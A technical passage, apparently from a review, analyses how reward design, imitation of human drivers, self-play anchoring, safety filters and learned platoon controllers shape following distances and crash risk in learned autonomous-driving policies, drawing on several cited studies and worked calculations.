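or 2.5 percentage points. If a timestep lasts a tenth of a second, this is the delay from following the same lead car at a time gap of two seconds instead of one. The car loses that second only once, however long the trip, because it then travels at the lead car's speed.

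A policy that crashes on 2% of its trips with a one-second gap therefore would not increase its reward by doubling the gap at the start of a route, even if doing so would prevent every crash. Halfway along the route, the penalty for the same delay is half as large, and the break-even reduction falls to about 1.3 points. With a tenth of the route left, it is about 0.25 points. The reward thus favours more caution near the destination, even if driving there is no more dangerous.

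These figures count only the following car's reward. The lead car can also lose 2 points in a rear-end crash. Counting both cars, as the summed training objective does, halves the break-even reduction if the delay holds up no one else.

Discounting, by contrast, favors shorter following distances. Most training methods multiply a reward k timesteps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Pal and colleagues include such a factor but don't give its value. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses 0.99 per tenth of a second. At that rate, a penalty five seconds ahead counts for 61% of its full value, and one ten seconds ahead for 37%, while a delay now counts almost in full.

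If the entire loss from the crash were ten seconds ahead, the break-even reduction at the start of the route would rise from 2.5 to roughly 7 points. Discounting also reduces the value of the arrival reward with every timestep of delay, but it matters less for immediate dangers, such as a lead car that is already braking.

### What people would pay to avoid a crash

With 200 timesteps of a tenth of a second each, a crash is penalized as much as a 40-second delay at the start of the route, though few people would accept a crash to arrive 40 seconds sooner.

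For a rough comparison, assume an hour of a driver's time is worth $20. A crash that does $2,000 of damage and injures nobody then costs as much as 100 hours of delay. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At the same hourly rate, that is equivalent to 66 years of delay.

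Knox and colleagues devised a test of how much crash risk is acceptable under a given reward function. They compare the rewards for a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and staying parked, then calculate the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward.

The test could be applied to nine published rewards for driving, including one for a racing game. Seven gave a higher total for crashing halfway through a trip than for staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would have allowed a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the roughly estimated rate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

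We can run the same test on the reward of Pal and colleagues, which was not among the nine. With the totals from the earlier example (0.75 for success, −1.19 for a crash halfway and −1 for staying parked), the break-even success rate p satisfies

0.75p − 1.19(1 − p) = −1,

which gives a p of about 0.1. The reward therefore prefers driving to staying parked even if nearly 90% of trips end in a crash. It does at least rank the certain crash below staying parked.

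A low crash penalty is useful early in training, when a car crashes so often that a heavy penalty could teach it not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it as the driving improves.

A policy trained with a low penalty may still crash rarely, because even a small penalty is enough to teach it to brake slightly earlier when that reliably prevents a crash. The size of the penalty matters most for rare dangers. If an emergency stop causes a crash once in a thousand trips, avoiding that risk would not justify an extra second of delay at the start of the route under this reward, but it would be worth six minutes under the assumed dollar values.

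The penalty is also the same for any collision, from touching a bumper to crashing at full speed. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an alternative penalty that includes the car's speed at the moment of collision, as Gigaflow's does.

### The cost to other traffic

Doubling the time gap delays the following car by a second, but on a busy road it can delay the cars behind by much more. The number of cars that one lane can carry is

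flow = speed/(car length + gap).

Suppose all cars are 5 metres long and travel at 15 m/s. If each leaves a gap of 2 metres plus the distance it travels in one second, it takes up 22 metres of road, and the lane carries about 2,455 cars an hour. With two seconds instead of one, each car takes up 37 metres and the flow falls by 41%, to about 1,459.

If only 1,200 cars arrive per hour, the lane has enough capacity with either gap. If 2,000 arrive, the longer gap leaves about 540 of them waiting after an hour, and the last one will wait 22 minutes. A car's own reward doesn't include the delay it causes other cars. The summed objective of Pal and colleagues could include that delay, but only for cars in the same simulation.

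The next table applies the flow formula to some of the safe distances at 15 m/s, with both cars travelling at the same speed.

| Required gap | Metres | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, 0.5 s reaction | 15.0 | 2,700 |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | 23.1 | 1,922 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, 1 s reaction | 26.0 | 1,742 |
| Two-second rule | 30.0 | 1,543 |

Halving the reaction time under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety lets the lane carry 55% more cars with the same safety guarantee. By contrast, changing only the gap trades safety against capacity.

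### Why very short gaps can slow traffic

For cars that all keep a steady speed, the formula implies that the shortest gap always allows the most traffic. But if the lead car slows from 15 to 12 m/s and the following car responds one second later, the gap shrinks by 3 metres in that second.

A car that keeps a one-second time gap needs 3 metres less space at the lower speed, so it can settle at 12 m/s immediately. With a half-second gap, it needs only 1.5 metres less, so it has to drop below 12 m/s for a while to regain the other 1.5 metres. The car behind it then faces a larger drop in speed than it did. In this simplified case, a disturbance grows whenever the response delay is longer than the time gap.

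In the road test of commercial cruise control, a 6 mph drop in speed grew to 19 mph along eight cars, or by about 18% per car. If it kept growing at that rate, the drop would reach 60 mph another seven cars back, enough to stop motorway traffic. Each stop wastes road capacity and could cause a rear-end crash.

*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes an experiment with one automated car and 20 others on a circular track. The automated car dissolved a stop-and-go wave, but the wave returned when a human took over the car's controls. In *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated car to dampen such waves while following recorded human drivers. Its speed oscillation fell by 54%, and that of the human-driven cars behind it fell by 8% to 28%.

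Drivers can smooth out a traffic wave without keeping a longer average gap. Mattas, Lucas-Alba and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique*, gave 12 people a course of about an hour on holding a steady speed and letting the gap grow and shrink instead of copying every speed change by the car ahead. Between simulator tests before and after the course, the standard deviation of the drivers' speed fell from 7.6 to 3.2 m/s and fuel use fell by 61%. Neither their average speed nor their average gap changed significantly.

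The drivers also varied their speed less in real cars on a closed circuit. But there was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

### The field test with 100 cars

In November 2022, researchers tested wave-smoothing in ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, using a fleet of 100 Nissans, Cadillacs and Toyotas (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*). A central server suggested target speeds based on live traffic data, and software in each car combined these with the car's own sensor readings. Some of this software was learned and some was hand-designed.

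Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, trained their controllers in a single-lane simulator. The controlled car followed a lead vehicle that replayed speeds recorded on I-24, and 24 simulated human drivers followed behind. In the real cars, the software could set the acceleration of the Toyotas, but in the other car models it adjusted the settings of the factory cruise control, so the manufacturer's system still kept the gap.

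brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley team's own account, puts the energy savings around the controlled cars at 15% to 20%. This figure covers neither travel time nor safety, and a week of testing with 100 cars is too short to detect a change in crash rates.

Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) report in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* that, during the same experiment, a single car with a hand-designed rather than learned controller also reduced speed oscillations in one of the motorway's four lanes.

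### Training with penalties for breaking rules

Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020), in *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*, measured both collisions and travel. They simulated 40 cars on a small road network and rewarded them in proportion to their speed. They trained the cars both with this reward alone and with an added penalty of 1 point per timestep for each rule a car broke, which was as much as it could earn in a timestep by driving at top speed. The three rules covered speed at intersections, distance to the car ahead and keeping to the right-hand lane. The researchers repeated the training 20 times.

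Drivers trained with the rules crashed less but travelled more slowly. Talamini and colleagues then varied the traffic from 10 to 80 cars. Without rules, collisions kept increasing with the number of cars. Rules kept collisions much lower, but the roads eventually became so congested that adding cars no longer increased the total distance travelled.

The drivers trained without rules also lost time to their own crashes, since wrecks blocked the road. Crashing had only minor consequences for them. In one version of the simulation, a crashed car stood still for just four seconds before driving on.

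The experiment applied all three rules together, so the distance rule's contribution is unclear. That rule was very strict if it used the full stopping distance, as its description suggests. Cars could brake at only 2 m/s² and see 50 metres ahead, so allowing for the 7-metre car length, a car travelling faster than about 13 m/s would break the rule whenever it could see a car ahead. In dense traffic this amounts to a speed limit, which could explain part of both the safety gain and the congestion.

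### Rewards for safety, efficiency and comfort

Zhu and colleagues gave safety, efficiency and comfort a term each. Their data were 1,341 stretches of car-following from a motorway near San Francisco, of which they used 70% for training. The lead car repeated its recorded movements, and the policy controlled the follower. Every tenth of a second, the reward was

log(TTC/7) + headway term − jerk²/3600,

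where TTC is the time to collision in seconds and the first term applies only below 7 seconds. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Headway is the time between the two cars passing the same point, and its term is highest for the values that human drivers kept most often. It peaks at about 0.65 for a headway of 1.3 seconds.

The three reward terms have equal weights but unequal effects. A time to collision of 3.7 seconds cancels the best possible headway reward, while a jerk of 5 m/s³, about the most the trained car produced, lowers the reward by only 0.007. A headway of two seconds adds 0.38, less than some shorter headways add, so the reward favours following more closely than the two-second rule allows.

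"Efficiency" here means a human-like headway, which leaves room for more cars on the road. It is a poor measure of travel time, because the follower cannot pass the recorded lead car.

The trained car kept headways of 1 to 2 seconds, compared with 0 to 6 for the human drivers. Its time to collision fell below 5 seconds in about 8% of events, against nearly 35% for the humans. It therefore had fewer close approaches without leaving very long gaps. But its safety was judged by time to collision, which it had been trained on, and it had exact information about the car ahead.

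Liu, Ma and Lai (2024), in *Dynamic Car-Following Model with Jerk Suppression for Highway Autonomous Driving*, objected that time to collision can be long even when two fast cars are very close. They replaced it with a penalty for any time gap shorter than

gap/(lead car's speed + √(2a_max × gap)),

with a_max set to 3 m/s². Rearranging this shows that the penalty starts exactly when the gap is shorter than the speed-matching distance. At equal speeds there is no penalty at all, so the new term does not fix the problem that prompted it. Only the headway term discourages tailgating there.

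The change still helped in some tests. On 1,881 events recorded on German roads that the policies had not trained on, the average number of collisions fell from 15 to 8.5. When Liu and colleagues also limited jerk for a smoother ride, collisions rose fivefold to 43.25, though they call the increase slight. They attribute it to gentler acceleration decisions, which may slow the response in an emergency.

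Another test widened the speed range of the recorded lead cars. With the range widened by 50%, the older reward led to as many as 2.4 collisions on average and the new one to none. At 90%, the worst results were almost the same, with 47.2 collisions for the older reward and 46.0 for the new one.

A more recent design has a similar gap in its safety term. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) rewards high speed and penalises a car for being close to the car ahead while travelling faster than it, so a car that tailgates at exactly the lead car's speed avoids the penalty.

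### Whether a larger gap is always safer

All else being equal, a longer gap gives the following car more room to stop, but in practice other things may change with the gap. When Liu and colleagues limited jerk without changing the safety term, the average time gap rose from 1.24 to 1.52 seconds. The policies still became more prone to collisions on unfamiliar recordings, because the longer gap did not make up for the restricted braking.

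A longer gap leaves more room behind a car that cuts in, although people often object to longer gaps because other drivers will cut into them. Suppose a 5-metre car moves into the middle of a 17-metre gap at 15 m/s, with all cars at the same speed. It leaves 6 metres behind it, a time gap of 0.4 seconds. In a 32-metre gap, it leaves 13.5 metres, or 0.9 seconds. If the car that cut in brakes hard and the following car brakes equally hard half a second later, the following car avoids a crash only if the original gap was 32 metres.

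The longer gap therefore makes each cut-in less dangerous, but may lead to more of them. It increases the overall risk only if the extra cut-ins add more risk than the extra room removes. Cut-ins add little travel time. Even if the car that cuts in also drops back to a 32-metre gap, the following car loses 37 metres, or about 2.5 seconds, so ten such cut-ins would add about 25 seconds to a trip.

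The training experiments do not show how often other drivers cut into the gap. Zhu and colleagues used only recordings in which both cars stayed in their lane, and cars in Pal and colleagues' experiments could not change lanes. Talamini and colleagues allowed lane changes but reported only total collisions. A direct test would run the same policy at several following distances among drivers who can change lanes, and record how often they cut in and how much room they leave.

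## Gaps learned from human driving, reward terms and safety filters

A policy trained only to arrive without crashing learns a gap that depends on its reward and its training traffic. Developers can get more control over the gap by training the policy on human driving, penalising it for following too closely, or adding a separate program that overrides it when the gap is too short.

### Copying human drivers

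A policy that imitates human drivers learns its following distance from recordings, which contain very little hard braking. In *High-Level Decision Making for Automated Highway Driving via Behavior Cloning*, Wang, Fernandez and Stiller found braking above 5 m/s² in only six of 107,613 trajectories recorded on German motorways. All six drivers were avoiding a crash with the car ahead. A policy trained to imitate these recordings would have almost no examples of the situation where its following distance matters most.

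*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Rowe and colleagues trained the same network, which plans a path from camera images, in two ways. One version imitated recorded human trajectories. The other practised in a simplified simulator where copies of it drove all the cars. A teacher policy, already trained by reinforcement learning, supplied the correct path for every situation the copies got into. The researchers then adapted this version to real camera images.

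In one example, the car approaches a vehicle that is slowing to a stop. The self-play version slows down and then steers around the stopped vehicle. The imitating version keeps planning a fast, straight path and hits the vehicle from behind. Rowe and colleagues attribute the crash to how rarely such moments appear in human recordings. This is a single illustrated case, and they give no rate of rear-end collisions.

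The wider results are mixed. On a benchmark built from reconstructed real scenes, the self-play version scored 38.5 and the imitating version 35.7. The self-play version also crashed at lower speeds, averaging 1.95 m/s compared with 5.27 m/s for the imitating version. But in the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause a collision, the imitating version scored 32.5 and the self-play version 21.6. The imitating version tended to drive fast enough to get away from those cars, while the self-play version yielded and often got stuck.

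Much of the benefit seems to come from practice, with or without self-play. A simpler version of Rowe and colleagues' network scored 18.6 from copying alone. The score rose to 30.1 when the network controlled one car and the teacher corrected it, and to 33.2 when copies of the network drove all the cars.

Imitation also reproduces human tailgating. In *Prediction model of an autonomous vehicle's behavior, based on Artificial Intelligence methods*, Pankiewicz (2024) tried to correct recordings of human driving before training on them. Since a recording shows what the lead car did next, an optimiser can calculate how the driver should have accelerated, within set limits on acceleration and distance to the lead car. The best of four policies trained only on recorded driving used these corrected recordings. The method assumes that the other cars would have driven the same way if the driver had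 accelerated differently, and it can't add emergencies that are missing from the recordings.

### Holding self-play close to human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues used human driving to restrain a self-play policy. They took 200 nine-second recordings, 30 minutes in total, of expert drivers at the wheel of Waymo's cars, and trained a network to predict what the driver would do. They then froze this network, called the anchor, and trained a new policy from scratch in self-play. Besides the usual reward for arriving safely, training included a penalty for differing from the anchor:

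penalty = 0.075 × Σ p_anchor × log(p_anchor/p_policy).

The sum runs over the possible actions, and the two p's are the probabilities of each action under the anchor and the policy. Suppose the anchor brakes 80% of the time in a given situation and otherwise holds its speed. A policy that brakes half the time gets a penalty of 0.014, and one that brakes only 5% of the time gets 0.14. Training calculates the penalty in the situations the policy gets into, including ones that don't appear in the recorded human driving.

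The policy can still depart from the anchor where doing so improves its reward, and it evidently did. In tests with recorded traffic, the anchor reached its destination without crashing or leaving the road in only 37% of scenarios, compared with 97% for the policy trained with it.

The table shows how often the tested car caused a collision or left the road in 10,000 scenarios with recorded traffic. The last column is for SMART, a separate model that learned from human driving alone.

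| Human driving used | At-fault collisions, self-play | Left the road, self-play | At-fault collisions, imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | – |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 25.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 52 days | – | – | 1.6% |

Anchoring self-play policies to half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made little further difference. However, the anchored cars left the road more often, so they completed about the same share of scenarios without any failure as pure self-play did (96.8% versus 96.7%). In the 200 scenarios with the most crossing paths, policies anchored to at least half an hour of driving caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time, compared with 4.9% without an anchor. Some of these collisions were probably unavoidable, because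 a recorded car cut in and left almost no room.

The collisions also became less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues measured severity by how much the impact changed the tested car's velocity. The share of at-fault collisions with a change above 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. Crashes above that threshold are serious, since the paper's formula gives a 15 mph change for two cars of equal mass at a closing speed of about 12 m/s (44 km/h).

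The paper lists 213 at-fault collisions without the anchor and 62 with it, but the published percentages can't come from those totals. One serious collision in 62 would be 1.6% and two would be 3.2%, so neither gives the reported 2.0%. The full set of percentages would fit 20 serious collisions out of 86 without the anchor and one out of 51 with it. The improvement is large with either set of totals, but the 2.0% probably represents a single crash.

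Episodes lasted 64 steps (6.4 seconds) on average with the anchor, compared with 38 steps (3.8 seconds) under pure self-play. Pure self-play strongly rewards speed, because each step of delay reduces the value of arriving by 1%, which compounds to 23% over the 26-step difference. Without the anchor, the car was on average 13.3 metres from where the human driver had been at the same moment, measured along the road. The anchor reduced this to 5.6 metres. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, the videos show that the larger error came from driving very fast.

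In the same videos, they saw the anchored cars keep larger following distances, avoid cutting in and yield at intersections, but they did not measure the gaps. The closest measure in the appendices is a score for how human-like the car's distance to the nearest object is, which improved with the anchor. That object may be beside or behind the car, so the score is weak evidence about following distance. The slower driving could account for some of the extra distance.

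*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a larger model of human driving as the anchor, which receives the whole traffic scene instead of a single car's view. On Waymo's realism benchmark, the policy scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play. An anchor model a tenth of the size worked almost as well. Chang and colleagues also found that a reward for reaching a destination makes cars accelerate unnaturally, and that they could remove this reward without losing realism once the policy had an anchor. Removing it should eliminate one of the pressures towards short gaps, but the scores do not measure following distance separately.

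An anchor has some of the same weaknesses as plain imitation. If the recorded drivers tailgate, the penalty pulls the policy towards tailgating. Half an hour of driving is also unlikely to include many emergency stops, so the anchor's prediction in an emergency is largely a guess, and the penalty pulls the policy towards it. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is unclear how much their results depend on the quality of the anchor.

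### Adding the gap to the reward

A developer can also penalise short gaps directly. Pankiewicz did this for a learned version of adaptive cruise control, with the reward

reward = −(v_set − v)² − a² − c_gap − c_crash.

Here v_set is the speed the driver has selected, v is the car's speed, a is its acceleration, and c_crash is a penalty for hitting the lead car. The gap term, c_gap, is 1 whenever the gap is shorter than the minimum under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and 0 otherwise. During training, the simulator calculates this minimum at every step and subtracts the penalty from the reward if the gap is too short. The policy learns to slow down earlier if doing so reduces the reward by less than the penalties it avoids.

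With speeds in metres per second and no further scaling, that is a weak incentive. Suppose a car is 10 metres too close to a lead car driving 5 m/s below the selected speed. The speed term already gives a penalty of 25 per step. To open the gap, the car could drop back at 1 m/s for ten seconds, which raises that penalty to 36 per step. With a decision every half second, this adds 220 in total. The longer gap then reduces the penalty by only 1 per step, so the car would have to follow the same lead car for almost two minutes afterwards to make up for the added penalty. Pankiewicz gives this reward as a general form, and the weights used in training may have been different.

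The gap term is also the same whether the gap is a metre too short or nearly zero. If a car cannot restore the full distance, restoring part of it therefore brings no benefit except a lower risk of a crash. A penalty that grew with the shortfall would fix this, but the policy could still keep too short a gap if other rewards outweighed the penalty, as with the car-following rewards that weigh safety against efficiency.

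PHASE, a recent self-play system for motorway traffic, has no headway term in its reward. Instead, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, penalise the rear car in a collision, or both cars if neither is clearly behind the other. A lead car in PHASE therefore has no reason to avoid sudden braking, unlike the lead cars of Pal and colleagues, which always shared the penalty. The following car should learn to allow for this.

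Each car's target speed, which can be as high as 40 m/s, creates the opposing pressure. As printed, the reward subtracts 0.07 per timestep for every metre per second that a car deviates from its target, so a car stuck 5 m/s below its target loses 0.35 per timestep. By the end of training, the collision penalty is 2.69, which equals about eight timesteps of this delay if it applies only once per collision. The cars pass through each other after colliding, so a long overlap may incur a larger total penalty.

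Qiu and colleagues trained PHASE only on invented traffic and then tested it on 512 recorded scenarios from German motorways, each with at least one lane change. On average, 96.3% of the cars reached their destination without causing a collision with another vehicle, compared with 26.6% for an earlier self-play method.

To check realism, Qiu and colleagues compared PHASE's traffic with 33,398 trajectories from real motorway driving. They used a motion-forecasting network to convert each trajectory into a list of numbers, then measured the distance between the real and simulated distributions. The distance was 5.52 for PHASE, which has no programmed gap, and 6.35 for the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), whose formula includes a desired gap. By this measure, PHASE's traffic was about 13% closer to real traffic. But the measure combines speeds, lane changes and everything else about a trajectory,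 so PHASE's following gaps could still be unrealistic, and Qiu and colleagues do not report these gaps.

### Overruling the policy with a safe-distance check

A safety filter is a program that checks a policy's commands before they reach the brakes and the accelerator. When the policy proposes an acceleration, the filter calculates the required following distance from the speeds of the car and the one ahead. Under the illustrative RSS values from earlier, that distance is 15.0 metres when both cars are travelling at 15 m/s. The filter then passes the command unchanged if the measured gap is 20 metres, but discards it and brakes if the gap is 14 metres.

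If the learned policy is trained to keep a gap of 12 metres, it will close in until the filter brakes, then close in again once the gap is safe. A gentler filter would limit the car's speed in advance, as Gipps's formula for the highest safe speed does. With either design, the shortest gap the car normally keeps is programmed rather than learned.

Wang and colleagues' motorway driving system uses RSS both to restrict manoeuvres and to override the controls. Its learned part is a formula that scores options such as keeping the lane, slowing down or moving left, using seven weights fitted to human lane changes and merges. A version of the IDM then sets the acceleration, so the ordinary following gap also comes from a formula. The car may start moving sideways only if its gaps to the cars ahead and behind satisfy RSS. If a gap later becomes unsafe, emergency braking replaces the IDM's command.

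The learned part also helps avoid these interventions. Before each decision, the system simulates every option 500 times and counts how often emergency braking would follow, and the learned formula lowers an option's score for this. In 1,500 simulated scenes where a fifth of the other vehicles drove aggressively, the car had to brake in an emergency 6 times, compared with 26 times for a car that simply stayed in its lane.

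A maneuver that passes a safety check when it begins can become unsafe before it ends. In the same simulations with well-behaved traffic, a rule-based lane changer triggered emergency braking 11 times. Wang and colleagues traced this to pairs of cars that moved into the same lane from opposite sides. Each lane change was safe when it began, but the two cars ended up too close together.

A strict filter also rejects many human maneuvers. With assumed braking of 10 m/s² for the lead car and 8 m/s² for the following car, only 76.1% of 12,380 human lane changes satisfied RSS, although the recordings contain no accidents. Wang and colleagues therefore relaxed the rule for lane changes, reasoning that a lead car is unlikely to brake fully without a visible cause. If the road ahead of the lead car is clear, their filter assumes it will brake at only half the maximum. This raised the share of lane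 changes that satisfied the rule to 92.1%.

The relaxed assumption can greatly reduce the required gap. At 30 m/s behind an equally fast car, with a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and no acceleration before braking, the required gap is 23 metres if the lead car brakes at 10 m/s², but only about 1 metre if it brakes at 5 m/s². The guarantee no longer applies if the lead car brakes fully for an animal or debris that the sensors missed. The relaxed rule is meant only for the lane change itself, after which the cars restore their usual distance.

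### How sensing errors weaken the guarantee

The RSS proof uses the true gap and speeds, but a filter has only measurements of them. If the measured gap is half a metre longer than the true gap, the car can follow half a metre too closely without triggering the filter.

Speed errors can matter more. In the example at 15 m/s, measuring the lead car's speed as 16 m/s reduces the calculated distance from 15.0 to 13.1 metres. A car following at 13.1 metres would hit the lead car at 4.8 m/s (17 km/h) in the worst case that RSS allows for. At 30 m/s, the same error reduces the distance by almost twice as much.

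A filter can compensate for errors with known limits, but it has to assume the shortest gap and the slowest lead car consistent with the measurements. If the gap could be wrong by 0.5 metres and the lead car's speed by 1 m/s, the required gap in the example rises from 15.0 to 17.3 metres. Late measurements also use up reaction time, so the assumed half-second has to cover delays from the sensors, software and brakes.

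No margin helps if the sensors miss the lead car, because the filter then has no gap to check. A filter that uses the same detections as the policy will miss the same cars, which is a good reason to give it a separate sensor. Wang and colleagues leave detection to other parts of the vehicle and test their system only in simulation.

### Learned certificates for platoons

A safety filter checks one situation at a time while the car is driving. Another approach is to prove in advance that a learned controller has a certain property in every situation within a given range. *Learning a Stable, Safe, Distributed Feedback Controller for a Heterogeneous Platoon* (Shaham and Padır, 2024) tried this for platoons, which are columns of automated vehicles that drive close together to save fuel and road space.

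They trained two small neural networks together. The controller sets a vehicle's acceleration from the errors in its gap and its speed relative to the vehicle in front. The certificate turns the errors of the whole platoon into a single number, which must be zero when every vehicle has the right gap and speed, positive otherwise, and smaller after every timestep. If these conditions hold throughout the range, the platoon always settles back to its intended spacing.

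During training, a solver searches the whole range for the state that violates these conditions most. Training continues from that state, and the cycle repeats until the solver finds no violations. The search becomes much harder as the platoon grows. Shaham and Padır completed it for two and three vehicles but gave up on larger platoons after 1,000 rounds, or about 18 hours.

Even a completed certificate proves only that the errors eventually die away, so a vehicle could hit the one in front before they do. Training penalises short gaps, but the solver does not check them. Ruling out collisions would need a different certificate, a barrier function, to show that the controller never lets a safe gap become unsafe. Shaham and Padır leave this to future work.

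Larger platoons had no certificate, so they were tested by experiment. Four small-scale cars completed ten runs on an indoor track, each ending in a sudden stop, without a collision. With a simple hand-designed controller, the cars sometimes collided at that stop.

In ten simulated runs, 100 vehicles kept an intended spacing of 5 metres without colliding while the leader sped up from 20 to 25 m/s and slowed down again. The runs did not include an emergency stop, and the illustrative RSS values require a gap of 22 metres at 20 m/s. Shaham and Padır also added random errors to the measured gaps and speeds. Their proof assumes exact measurements, so it does not cover those errors even in a platoon of three.

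## Whether a learned gap holds among unfamiliar drivers

In self-play, a policy learns its following distance behind copies of itself. The gap it learns depends on when and how hard those copies brake, so it may be long enough behind them but too short behind a car that brakes differently.

Suppose the copies rarely brake harder than 3 m/s², the rate above which both Gigaflow and the Tartu simulations penalise braking. Two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 5 metres apart, and the following car can brake at 6 m/s² after half a second. If the lead car brakes at 3 m/s², the gap never falls below 4.25 metres. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the cars collide after 1.3 seconds at a closing speed of 5.7 m/s (20 km/h). The following car would have needed a gap of 12.2 metres to avoid the crash. Among copies that brake gently, the extra 7 metres would prevent no crashes and would slightly delay arrival,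 so training does not favour the longer gap.

An unfamiliar car can also cause trouble by accelerating slowly. PufferDrive, a simulator used in several recent self-play studies, by default lets a learned car accelerate at up to 4 m/s², while a typical Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) car reaches only 1 m/s². Two seconds after setting off at these rates, the learned car has covered 8 metres and the IDM car 2, so a follower that accelerates as if the car ahead were a copy of itself could close a 6-metre gap.

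Following distance may therefore be one of what Cornelisse and colleagues call "alien driving conventions", which work well among copies and badly among people.

### The same policy in different traffic

BehaviorBench, a benchmark Distelzweig and colleagues published in May 2026, tests this directly. In each scenario, the planner under test drives one car and a separate model drives the other vehicles. Changing that model puts the same planner in different traffic on the same roads.

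Distelzweig and colleagues trained a policy in self-play for 10¹¹ steps, summed across all cars, which is more than 300 years of driving at ten steps per second. The reward covered only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. The table compares the results of this plain policy and a hybrid planner in the 1,000 interactive scenarios.

| Other traffic | Score, plain policy | At-fault collisions, plain policy | Reached goal, plain policy | Score, hybrid | At-fault collisions, hybrid |
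|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the plain policy | 59.5 | 0.5% | 96.9% | 74.0 | 0.3% |
| IDM cars | 45.1 | 4.0% | 80.2% | 57.1 | 0.8% |
| SMART, trained on human driving | 47.2 | 4.6% | 81.5% | 62.9 | 2.3% |
| Log replay | 37.1 | 21.2% | 63.7% | 52.4 | 11.5% |

The scores are averages over the three training runs, but the percentages seem to come from a single run. The scores published beside the percentages differ slightly from the averages.

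The plain policy caused 5 collisions in 1,000 drives among its copies and 40 among IDM cars. This increase of 3.5 percentage points explains only part of the fall in its score, because the share of drives that reached the goal fell by almost 17 points. In many of the other failed drives, the car presumably got stuck, ran out of time or was hit by another car.

Under BehaviorBench's rules, a car is at fault if it drives into a vehicle ahead, hits a stationary one, or touches another vehicle from the side while changing lanes. It is also at fault for any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist. The published rates do not separate these cases, so we don't know how many of the 40 collisions came from following too closely.

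Log replay is the harshest test for a policy that relies on other cars making room, because the recorded cars don't react to it. Human drivers do react, so the risk among them is probably lower than 21.2%.

Longer training did not steadily reduce the policy's collision rate among IDM cars. Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions of the policy saved at intervals during training. The collision rate stayed close to zero among copies of the policy, but it remained about ten times higher among IDM cars. The difference was even larger for a second policy, whose reward also covered comfort and lane position.

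### Combining the policy with a rule-based planner

The hybrid planner in the table combines the learned policy with PDM, the rule-based planner that did better in routine traffic. At each step, PDM projects every other vehicle four seconds ahead at its present speed and direction. It simulates 15 plans that follow the IDM with different target speeds, then scores them for rule compliance, progress and comfort. The hybrid carries out the highest-scoring plan if its score is above zero.

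If all 15 fail, the hybrid takes the learned policy's eight most probable actions, simulates each for one second under the same assumption about other vehicles, and picks the one that does best on the benchmark's own scoring formula. Using this formula should raise the score, but the hybrid also caused fewer collisions in all four kinds of traffic.

The 15 plans come from the IDM, so a formula sets the hybrid's gap whenever one of them is usable. The prediction adds little protection against sudden braking because it shares the main assumption of the speed-matching distance, that the lead car holds its speed. In the example with two cars at 15 m/s and a 5-metre gap, the prediction shows no danger. If the lead car then brakes at 8 m/s², it slows to 14.2 m/s in a tenth of a second. If it held that speed, a follower at 15 m/s would not reach it within four seconds, so the prediction still shows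 no collision. It shows one a tenth of a second later. The planner can then respond quickly, but the gap may already be too short.

Simulating the learned policy's actions for longer than a second lowered the hybrid's scores in interactive traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to the fixed predictions, which leave out how other drivers would respond to the planner and so make it overly cautious.

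The hybrid's at-fault collision rate still depends heavily on the other drivers. It was almost 40 times higher in log replay than among copies of the learned policy. PDM alone caused collisions in only 3.1% of the log-replay drives, but it reached the goal in just 21%.

### Failures of the Tartu policies

In their August 2026 Tartu study, Sisask and colleagues also examined individual failures. They tested their policies in Waymax, a simulator based on recorded traffic scenes, with IDM cars as the other traffic. The better policy collided in 2.2% of scenarios.

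Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures. In 14% of them, or about eight, a vehicle ahead or coming from the side braked and the policy hit it. A gap learned among copies of the policy would produce this kind of failure, although some of the eight may have been conflicts with crossing traffic. Hitting the road edge was more common, at 32%. In another 20%, a vehicle appeared in front of the tested car or overlapping it at the start, which no following distance could have prevented.

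They conclude that the policies rely too much on other vehicles to cooperate. The tests used the largest collision penalty from training, so a reckless setting does not explain this. One possible cause is that the policy's strongest braking command in training was 4 m/s², or 4.4 m/s² with the random variation between cars, so it never had to follow a copy of itself that braked at 8 m/s².

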